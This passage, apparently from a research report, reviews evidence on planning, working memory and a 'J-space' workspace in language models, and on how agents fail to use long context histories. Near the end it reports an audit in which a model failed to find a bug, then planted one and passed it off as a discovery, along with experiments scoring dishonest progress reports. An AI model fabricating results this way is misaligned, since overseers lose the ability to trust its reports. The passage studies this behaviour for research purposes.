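Even so, the network counts against the claim that long-horizon planning needs a global workspace *in principle*. It represents and revises plans about 50 steps long, and the version without pooling performs equally well on the standard levels. Both versions relay information to distant squares, which is consistent with the weaker half of premise 3, that a fact must be able to reach whichever process needs it. However, on simple but long zigzag levels, the modified agent succeeded on boards up to 15 × 15 and failed on larger ones, no matter how long it waited before acting.

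### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess provides an example with a much shorter horizon. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search procedure. In the positions they selected, the network's choice of move depended on internal information about the move it would make after the opponent's reply, a horizon of three moves counting both players'.

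Leela's network chooses its move in one forward pass and can start afresh on the next turn, because the board shows nearly everything that matters. This counts against the idea that look-ahead requires, in principle, a memory that *persists* between decisions. It is weaker evidence than the Sokoban result against the need for global availability. Leela's network is a transformer with a token for each square, so attention can carry information between any two squares in a single layer. The ordinary architecture therefore already provides wide access, even though nobody designed a limited-capacity workspace.

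### Planning by imagined rollouts

A learned world model is a network that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. An agent can use it to simulate several sequences of actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. Such an agent clearly compares distant consequences, because its designers programmed it to.

Sun and Zhu (2026) describe one such planner in *MemWM*. It converts the current image and an image of the goal into vectors. It then samples many random action sequences and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. It scores each sequence by the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert^2$ between the predicted final vector $\hat z_T$ and the goal vector $z_g$. It keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats the process.

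Fixed connections are enough here because the designer knows in advance which component needs each item. The world model needs states and actions, the scoring step needs the predicted result and the goal, and the selection step needs the sequences and their scores. In Sun and Zhu's tests, a planner of this kind called LeWorldModel, which has no added memory, reached 85.8% of goals that were at most 25 steps away, in tasks that included pushing a block into position and moving through two rooms. This is probably the clearest counterexample to the claim that planning needs a global workspace in principle. Like the search programs described earlier, the planner still has to keep its candidate sequences and scores while it compares them, so the result supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

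Sun and Zhu then added a memory bank of ten slots, and average success rose to 89.9%. The improvement ranged from 0.7 percentage points on block pushing to 7.3 on a task with a robot gripper and a cube. They also tested goals up to 50 steps away. On a robot-arm task, the planner with memory still succeeded 88% of the time, while LeWorldModel's success fell faster as the distance grew.

As Sun and Zhu describe it, the slots hold trained parameters, and what the planner retrieves depends only on those parameters and the current state. It would therefore retrieve the same thing in two episodes that reached the same state through different histories. An agent at the junction of a T-maze, for example, could not use the bank to recall which cue it had seen. The design therefore doesn't support the conclusion that planning further ahead requires more memory of the past. The bank seems to store general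 knowledge about stages of a task. In block pushing, one slot was most active as the agent approached the block and another as it began to push.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. With 5, 15 or 20 slots, average success was between 85.7% and 86.5%, about the same as with no memory bank. Sun and Zhu chose ten slots because ten worked best, apparently on the same tasks, so part of the advantage may come from picking the best-scoring number. Their version also runs its predictor twice for each imagined step, so some of the benefit could come from the extra computation.

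### Whether memory span limits the planning horizon

The survey by Chen and colleagues makes a more direct claim about memory. It reports that the effective memory span of a transformer-based world model bounds its planning horizon, and cites this as a finding of *On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025). *On Memory* states this limit as the motivation for the research, not as a finding. No agent in the experiments plans anything, and Laird and Clark explicitly leave the effect on task performance to future work.

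Laird and Clark measured recall for 20 combinations of four ways to store the past and five ways to feed it back into the network. The model first processed a sequence of views from a two-room maze with random wall colours, which filled its memory. It then received only the views from before that sequence and had to predict the sequence in imagination for 10, 20 or 50 steps.

The best combination at ten steps compressed the past into a fixed-size matrix and placed the result in front of the model's input. It scored 0.78 for similarity to the true images, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.70 for a model without added memory. At 50 steps, the same combination had the largest error in the model's internal predictions of all the storage methods in that comparison. Adding the same compressed memory directly to the network's internal vectors worked better at 20 and 50 steps. So how a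 memory enters the network affects how long it remains useful, even when the storage method is the same.

Interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's movements, show a similar loss over longer runs. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) scored 12 models and reports that their mean memory score fell from 65.41 on short runs to 41.28 on long ones, while their response to actions stayed comparatively stable. *Memorizon* (2026) compared seven systems on 60-second walks that returned to an earlier place, and only two, including the paper's own, showed a clear memory of it. Training sets part of the limit. In a pilot experiment in *Infinite-World* (2026), a model trained on sequences of up to four chunks of video lost its memory of the scene when it had to continue for six.

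These results make the proposed limit plausible for some tasks. If an imagined route leads back into a room that the model has forgotten, the planner will evaluate the wrong room. But a long rollout can also fail because small prediction errors accumulate, even when the planner doesn't need to remember anything. Sun and Zhu's tasks mostly keep the relevant scene in view, so they mainly test for accumulated error. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary how much the planner needs to remember while keeping rollout length fixed.

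The evidence on memory in world models is therefore about whether current systems need it, over rollouts of about 10 to 50 steps in the controlled experiments. It doesn't yet establish how much memory planning needs, even in those systems, and it does little to show whether that memory has to be global.

One of Laird and Clark's ablations bears on global access. They fed the memory into all four layers of the network, only the first, or only a middle one. When they placed the memory in front of the input, the internal errors were large at all three horizons unless every layer received it. When they added it to the residual stream, a single layer was enough. Later layers read from that stream, so one addition can reach all of them without a separate workspace.

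## Shared representations inside a language model

The residual stream and attention let information spread widely through a transformer, but each circuit in a trained model could still write in a format that only one other circuit can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a common format in Claude, the family of language models that their employer, Anthropic, develops.

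The researchers started from studies of people, in which the usual sign that information has reached the global workspace is that the person can report it. They first found the representations that make a model ready to say a particular word, and then tested whether the model also uses them to reason.

### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we change the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change affects what later layers compute at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For a small change, the effect on the final layer is approximately linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

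$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from whatever the model is doing with that word in one text. In a question about legs, the pattern for "spider" raises the probability of "8". Over a thousand unrelated texts such effects should largely wash out, which leaves the pattern's tendency to make the model say "spider" sooner or later.

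To read a vector, the researchers replace all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then apply the model's own final step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function $\text{norm}$ rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ scores every token in the vocabulary, which gives a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so treats every layer as if it used the same format as the final layer. It finds much of the same content in the later layers but mostly noise in the earlier ones.

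The 1,000 texts were only 128 tokens long, so the lens finds representations by their effects within that distance. Those representations may well matter for longer, but the lens could miss one that affects the model's words only after thousands of tokens.

Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a vector that stands for one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough of these vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity. An activation lies in the J-space if it is a weighted sum of a few token vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Any other activation splits into the nearest such sum, which is its J-space part, and a remainder.

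### How swaps and ablations work

To swap one concept for another, the researchers put the two token vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap subtracts 2.8 units of the "spider" vector and adds 2.8 units of the "ant" vector. The part of the activation orthogonal to both vectors stays the same. The researchers usually make the swap at every token position across a band of layers.

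The broad ablations remove the activation's component along each of the ten most active token vectors at each position. They exclude any token among the model's ten most likely next words, because removing those would stop the model from saying its answer rather than from working it out.

Most experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some are repeated on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5. Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth. The J-space has coherent contents from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers the lens gives mostly noise, and in later layers it gives mostly the next word.

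### Steps the model never writes down

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to "6".

They repeated this with 50 questions that each need one unspoken intermediate fact. After the swap, the model's top choice was the answer that fits the new intermediate in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would supply the answer directly. If so, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should work at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

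A more basic worry is circularity. The researchers chose the token vectors for their influence on later computation, so it is not very surprising that changing them has large effects. To address this, they built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split the resulting probe into its J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder.

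| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap (90 questions) |
|---|---|
| The token vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The remainder has some influence of its own, but most of it disappears when the researchers stop the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers (last row). So the remainder seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space, where the next step of the inference reads it.

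Longer chains show the same pattern. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21 reaching the top around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. Replacing 42 with 63 instead favoured 70 (63 + 7), because only the addition remained.

### One concept and several readers

Premise 3 is about items that many processes might need, so the most relevant experiment tests whether several processes can use the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts that ask different things about France, such as its capital, language and continent, and replaced the model's representation of France with that of China, using the same edit each time. The model then gave the answer for China every time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general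 readers, argues that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one of the answers.

That argument seems to overlook another explanation. The swap acts at every token position and over many layers, so it would also change several copies of "France" if they were all in the same format. The experiment is good evidence for a common format, which any circuit that takes a country as input can read, but weaker evidence for a single shared copy. The difference may not matter much for premise 3, because either arrangement lets an item reach circuits that nobody specified in advance.

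The swap worked better for countries, such as France, than for the other categories tested. The full test covered 16 functions of countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per function. The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. It failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the shared format, or it may represent them in that format along directions that the lens misses.

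Some processes use the same information without reading it from the J-space. When the researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also uses a count of the characters in a line to decide where to break it. During ordinary continuation, this count doesn't appear in the J-space, and a swap that would add about twenty characters doesn't move the line break. When the model has to state the count, numbers appear in the J-space and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

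This is roughly the division from the earlier discussion of premise 3. The line-breaking process always needs the character count, so a private route is enough. When a prompt requires something unusual, such as the first letter of the count written as a word, the model must first put the count into the shared format.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The experiment closest to planning uses a rhyming couplet. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already shows "fight" at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

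This meets the strictest of the four conditions from the `schema.sql` example, that information shapes choices before the moment it applies, but only over a very short distance. The rhyme is in the J-space six words before the model writes it. Anthropic's summary describes the whole line as changing after such a swap, but in the paper's worked example only the last two words change, so the example shows the rhyme affecting only one word before it.

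The experiment also doesn't show whether the model compared options. It may have weighed "fight" against "light" and "sight", or settled on the first rhyme that came up. Another test comes slightly closer to showing a choice between strategies. The researchers showed the model a series of A-or-B choices ending in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for its next choice. The J-space contained "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, although the prompt mentioned both. Swapping them reversed the choice in both directions. The J-space can therefore hold a chosen strategy that determines the next action, at least when the action follows immediately.

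### What the model can do without the J-space

If multi-step inference depends on the J-space, then removing its contents should damage inference more than other abilities. Gurnee and colleagues applied the ten-vector ablation to 14 tasks, at three strengths covering different numbers of layers. Even the heaviest ablation left Sonnet 4.5 about as good as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. On the questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

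The two groups of tasks differ in how the model must answer, as well as in whether they require inference. Most of the tasks that survived require the model to choose or copy an answer, while most of the damaged ones require it to produce one. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was among the damaged tasks, even though many such questions need only one fact. Part of the loss may therefore come from having to generate an answer rather than recognise one. The targeted swaps change one concept and leave the task the same, so they are better evidence that inference in particular goes through the J-space.

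A smaller ablation is relevant to prohibitions like the one about `schema.sql`. The researchers gave the model sentences that imply a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country described or a country *not* described. Removing the vector for "France" between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. So the model could name France without the shared representation but needed it to avoid doing so. An agent might likewise edit a protected file fluently while lacking the representation that would have stopped it, though the study did not test this.

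The swaps and ablations support the claim that these present-day models depend on a shared format to combine facts they have not written down. The results don't establish that every possible planner needs such a format, and the Sokoban network is a counterexample to that broader claim.

### How written steps replace internal memory

One comparison in the ablation study has direct consequences for agents. The ablation badly hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, when the model had to answer immediately, but did much less harm when it could write out its reasoning first. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to carry in the J-space.

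A result that the model does not write down isn't necessarily lost at the next token. In one experiment, researchers added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model was reading a user message that asked it to report any injected thought. The model named the concept only at the point in its reply where the report was due. A small group of attention heads, the parallel lookups within each layer, seems to carry such content between positions. Disabling the 1% of heads that relay J-space content most faithfully cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's predicted next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

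So a model has some memory across tokens that it doesn't write out. But attention works layer by layer, so each unwritten step has to happen at a higher layer than the step it depends on, however many tokens lie between them. A chain of such steps can't be longer than the number of layers, and in practice it is much shorter. In the arithmetic example, the first result appeared about 70% of the way up the layers, and the third was ready only at the top.

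Writing a result as a token removes this limit, because the model can then use its full depth for the next step. However, a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector used to choose it has thousands of components. Gurnee and colleagues describe the combined system as having no limit on the number of serial steps, but severely restricted bandwidth each time the model passes information on through a token.

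Writing also makes each step easier. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the operands of the first addition, 4 and 17, had almost no effect on the answer, which suggests that the model adds two such numbers outside the J-space. A long calculation written out as familiar sums may therefore need little internal workspace at any point. This would explain why the ablated model coped even though the ablation continued while it was writing. The explanation might not apply to work with unfamiliar steps, such as judging whether a design will eventually force a schema change.

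Written reasoning weakens the case that globally available memory has to be *internal* to the network. But text in the context window is available to every layer of every later pass, so it is more widely available than the activation it replaces. If the coding agent writes at step 20 that the second design would break the rule about `schema.sql`, all its later computations can read that otherwise temporary result while the text remains in context. A model that succeeds this way is still using shared memory, so its success doesn't show that planning is possible without it.

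### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated capacity by rebuilding activations from token vectors and counting how many vectors they could add before the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical count was about 25. Those vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

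A test with word lists showed that 25 vectors represent far fewer than 25 ideas. The model read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers checked which of those words were among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared when all the middle layers were counted together, but only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which also brought the individual words into the top 25. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

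The model can represent two things at once, but sometimes less reliably. When asked to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, it represented both, often at the same token. When one of the two was a sum, the answer and the other concept almost never shared a token, and the share of trials in which the answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence fell from 95% to 72%.

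These findings make the J-space a poor candidate for a store that lasts 400 steps. If one colour word can displace a list of animals, a rule about a database file will probably not stay in the J-space through hours of test output. Gurnee and colleagues note that the workspace doesn't have to maintain its own contents, because attention can fetch earlier representations from the context. The J-space is therefore closer to Shanahan's idea of a communication channel than to working memory as a container.

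Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that selects which items enter the J-space, though the question the model has to answer clearly plays a part. When asked to predict the next word of a passage, the model supplied an adjective without the word "adjective" appearing in the J-space. When asked what part of speech would come next, the word did appear there, although the text was the same. A long-running agent depends on this mechanism to bring a rule into the J-space when nobody asks about it.

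### What Dehaene and Naccache make of it

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, who had developed the brain-based version of global workspace theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, calls the finding a landmark. They see the closest parallels in the J-space's limited capacity, its wide connections to the rest of the network, and its use in flexible reasoning but not in routine processing. They also stress that it emerged in training without being designed, which suggests to them that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible processing. They discussed drafts with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, and some of the experiments grew out of those exchanges, so they are not detached reviewers.

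One of their objections was that the first draft did not demonstrate ignition, the all-or-none entry into the workspace. A later experiment gave the model artificial blends of two country names. In the early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it switched abruptly to one country or the other, even for the most ambiguous blends. If this happens with other kinds of content, it could hinder planning under uncertainty, where an agent with a good belief state would keep both possibilities open.

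Recurrence is the difference that matters most for long horizons. Loops between brain areas sustain the contents of the human workspace, so a thought can persist and develop without being spoken. A transformer's forward pass runs once from bottom to top. Dehaene and Naccache offer two reasons why the gap may be smaller than it looks. Successive layers can perform some of the steps that the brain performs over successive moments, as in the arithmetic example, and the model takes its own output as input, which creates a loop through the text. Written reasoning uses this same loop and is limited by how little information the text can carry. They add that a conversation doesn't change the model's long-term connections, so the model keeps no episodic memory of the conversation.

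They also report the only result here that directly tests holding information across a delay. In animals and people, learning that one stimulus predicts another appears to require conscious access when a gap of a second or two separates them, but not when they overlap. Lindsey proposed an equivalent test for Claude. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impairs completion across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent.

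If the result holds up, it would be the first sign that the J-space matters for linking distant pieces of information as well as for combining facts at one moment. It would also be slightly puzzling, because attention reaches the first word equally well across any of these gaps. Identifying the first word as the relevant one may depend on the J-space. Alternatively, longer gaps may make the task harder, and the ablation may hurt performance on any hard task. Dehaene and Naccache give no gap lengths, trial numbers or effect sizes, so we can't yet choose between these explanations.

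### From a line of verse to a long task

Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate planning across one line of verse and unspoken reasoning within a sentence or two. They also examine long agentic transcripts, but use them to look for dishonesty.

In one case, from an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the turning point and "fake" throughout the stretch in which the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. This suggests that the J-space can carry an assessment of a course of action while the agent is deciding whether to take it. But the researchers read these contents without changing them, so it is unclear whether the contents affected the decision.

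A training experiment on similar material provides causal evidence. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then had it continue from the end of 27 long transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug, and asked for a progress report without first interrupting it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07, down from 0.25 before the training. Ablating 176 vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The J-space can therefore influence what a model writes at the end of a long agentic history. But the influential content came from training, so the experiment doesn't show that the model carried a fact forward from the start of the task.

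All of these results come from Anthropic, the company that trains the models. It has released its code and helped set up a public demonstration on open-weight models, so other groups can test the method elsewhere.

The lens may need to improve before researchers can use it to study longer plans. It has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and a file name like `schema.sql` would probably appear in pieces. An extension handles longer words, but it sometimes shows the final answer and misses the steps in between. A harder problem is that the lens lists concepts without the relations among them, and a plan consists largely of relations, such as which step comes first and which option the agent has rejected. A list containing "schema", "change" and "forbidden" would look the same whether the agent had ruled out the change or was about to make it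 anyway.

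## Information in the context window that goes unused

Because the J-space holds so little, a rule that an agent must follow for 400 steps has to stay in the context window. The window therefore looks like the best candidate for a globally available working memory in a language-model agent. It remains uncertain how reliably the model reads the right part of the window at the right time.

### How a growing history competes for attention

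In principle, the model can use anything in the window, because the software stores the keys and values of every earlier token for later queries. But a key depends only on the text up to its own token, so the model computes the keys for the rule long before it sees the failing test. Those keys have to match queries from situations the model has not yet met, which is another form of the difficulty behind premise 3. The model also can't edit earlier text, so to revise an item it has to write a new version further down, and the old version stays in the window and competes with the new one.

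This competition is easy to quantify in a simple case. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points above each of $n$ distractors, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+n}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the relevant token's weight is about 0.60 with 100 distractors, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. Its score exceeds every distractor's by the same margin in all three cases, but with 10,000 distractors it supplies 1.5% of the layer's weighted average.

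An item with a weight of 0.015 can still be readable. If the distractors' value vectors are equally long and point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and the relevant value's contribution is about 15 times as large as the combined noise with 100 distractors and still 1.5 times as large with 10,000. Training can also increase the margin. Keeping the weight at 0.60 with 10,000 distractors takes a margin of about 9.6 instead of 5, because the required margin grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Close lookalikes are harder to deal with, because a single distractor with the same score as the relevant token, such as a rule about a different file, gets exactly as much weight, however short the context.

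The formula explains why a long history might cause trouble, but how much trouble depends on the margins a model has learned to produce.

### Lost in the middle, then and now

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues described an effect they called "lost in the middle". They gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did worse when that document was in the middle of the prompt than when it was near the beginning or the end.

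The effect of a document's position has since shrunk. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with 20 documents per question and put the useful document in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. The test also used far less text than an agent accumulates over hours of work.

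*General Decision Models* (2026) still finds the older pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model Li and colleagues tested, and in GLM-5.3. Accuracy fell as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. With all lengths combined, accuracy was lowest when the sentence containing the supporting evidence was near the middle. The two findings may be compatible, because one sentence in 16,000 tokens is a smaller item to find than one document in 20.

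*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the weakness is inevitable in deep transformers because it is present before training starts. In a model with half a billion parameters, the dip in the middle deepened during training, relative to the influence of the most recent tokens. The paper leaves open whether specially designed training could remove the dip. The small gaps Li and colleagues found suggest that training at scale already compensates for most of it, at least on this kind of question.

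The position of information in the context explains only part of why models fail to use it. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their context and apply it, reports that every model did worse as the context grew. Letting a model reason longer often helped more on long contexts than on short ones. But the longer contexts also contained more to learn, so even a reader with perfect attention would probably do somewhat worse on them.

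### When the model can recite the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter experiment in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, changing only the length of the input. They put each short problem's facts at the start and its question at the end, and inserted irrelevant text between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

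With its input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, as many as with short input, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Across five models and several kinds of task, the declines ranged from 13.9% to 85%. The models resemble a human participant who can state a rule but doesn't follow it, although their task was to solve a problem rather than obey an instruction.

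Performance also fell when the inserted text was blank space, and it fell by a similar amount when the researchers masked the inserted tokens so that the model could not attend to them. Masked tokens get no weight, so the competition in the softmax example can't explain this decline. Only the distance between the facts and the question differed from the short version. Models may have had less training in combining information across such distances.

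The models date from 2024, and results for the stronger ones were less consistent. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics problems and 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions, while a Gemini model gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. This drop was so much larger than its other losses that it may have a cause specific to that test.

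Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They asked the model to copy out the relevant evidence, then placed the copy directly before the question in a new, shorter prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4% on long-context tasks where it was already doing well.

### More tokens or more steps

A longer agent run has more steps as well as more tokens, and the extra steps can themselves cause failures because one mistake often leads to another. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), nine models worked on software tasks that required chains of dependent repairs. Context length did most of its growing by a depth of four repairs, but scores kept falling at greater depths. Scores also fell with depth among runs of similar context length, so context length can't fully explain the decline.

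In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than context length. In synthetic tasks of up to 32 operations, success fell faster with each doubling of the number of steps when the model had a shortened history than when it had the full one. But shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work, so the result shows that the history was useful and doesn't rule out that length also does harm. The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

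Old material can also have too much influence. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models that searched for answers to difficult questions, with context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the search went on, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers with low confidence, long before the window was full. On the BrowseComp test, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way. Among runs of similar length, such endings were generally more common when a larger share of the steps had made no progress.

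Telling the models to keep searching, up to twice per run, barely helped. For GLM-4.7, it reduced the rate from 58.2% to 57.8%. Replacing the older history with a summary worked much better, raising the model's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 49.0%, though the model also made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain came from searching more. As a working memory, the context window lacks a way to discard information. Dead ends stay in it until the harness removes them, whereas a person can forget them after taking a break.

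### Meta's memory agent

The most direct evidence that agents fail to use their own history comes from *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta AI, 2026). It describes agents that identify a requirement and later violate it while fixing something else, or see a command fail and then retry a nearly identical one. The paper calls this behavioral state decay, meaning that information that should shape the agent's next decision no longer does. The term covers both information that has dropped out of the context window and information still in it, so it combines what this report calls loss of access and failure of use.

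Their remedy leaves the acting agent unchanged and runs a second model, the memory agent, beside it. In the experiments, the memory agent runs at every step. It reads the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank that it maintains. The bank holds stable facts, such as requirements and file paths, and a record of what the acting agent tried and what happened. It also holds a note on progress and unresolved risks, but the acting agent never sees this note.

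At each step, the memory agent updates the bank by saving or deleting entries, then writes either a short reminder or nothing. A reminder appears only in the acting agent's next call, alongside its usual context. The memory agent is supposed to write one only when a stored item is likely to affect the next decision, and to avoid general advice about strategy.

In one test case, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but a tool had shown that he was a regular member. Without the memory agent, the acting agent took the customer's word and paid compensation. When the memory agent was running, the acting agent received a reminder to rely on the verified record. In a programming task, the acting agent was reminded that its current pattern for recognising internet addresses missed single-digit numbers.

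Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. In τ²-Bench, the agent has simulated customer-service conversations and must follow rules. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

| Benchmark | Acting agent | Success alone | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
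| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 conversations) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 conversations) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

With reminders, Sonnet 4.5 solved 7 more terminal tasks and 19 more conversations, and Opus 4.6 solved 2 more tasks and 7 more conversations. These counts are small. If we treat the two Sonnet runs on Terminal-Bench as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, nearly as large as the gain of 8.3. Because both runs used the same tasks, the true uncertainty is probably somewhat lower, and all four differences are positive.

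### Whether the facts were still in the window

A reminder could help by restoring information that the acting agent no longer had. Wu and colleagues say that the information may still have been in the context window, but they don't measure how often it was. Other work on the same or similar benchmarks suggests that it was nearly always still there.

Wu and colleagues used a harness in the style of Terminus-2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which ran Opus 4.6 with a 200,000-token window, reports that Terminus-2 by default summarises the history only when fewer than 8,000 tokens of the window are left. With a window of that size, it would not summarise until about 192,000 tokens had been used.

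Few runs seem to come close to that. *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest prompt in each Terminal-Bench task for four models that kept their full history. The median was between 9,472 and 17,560 tokens, depending on the model, and the longest prompt in any task was 131,157 tokens. The study used a different harness and did not test Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison is indirect, but the margin is wide.

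The customer-service conversations are probably shorter still. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports an average of 7,082 tokens and a maximum of 12,495 for airline and retail conversations from the same family of benchmarks.

The acting agent therefore probably had nearly all of its history in its context window. A reminder that only repeats part of this history gives the agent no new information, so if such reminders improve performance, this suggests that the agent had failed to use what it already had. It either didn't attend to the fact or didn't treat it as relevant to what it was doing. The reminder puts a second copy of the fact at the end of the context, as Du and colleagues did with recited evidence, and signals that the fact matters now.

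### Reminders or advice

This inference holds only if the reminders add nothing but facts from the history, which is doubtful. Opus 4.6 is a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, so when it writes that a pattern misses single-digit numbers, it may have worked that out itself. Sonnet would then be getting help with the task rather than a reminder.

In one ablation, Wu and colleagues at Meta removed the memory bank, so the helper could use only what it saw at the time. With Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-Bench, this version solved 60.8% of the conversations, against 61.2% for the full system in the same set of comparisons and 55.0% for Sonnet alone. Most of the average gain therefore didn't require a stored record of the history. The bank mattered more on the airline conversations, where the full system solved 78%, Sonnet alone 68%, and the version without the bank 62%.

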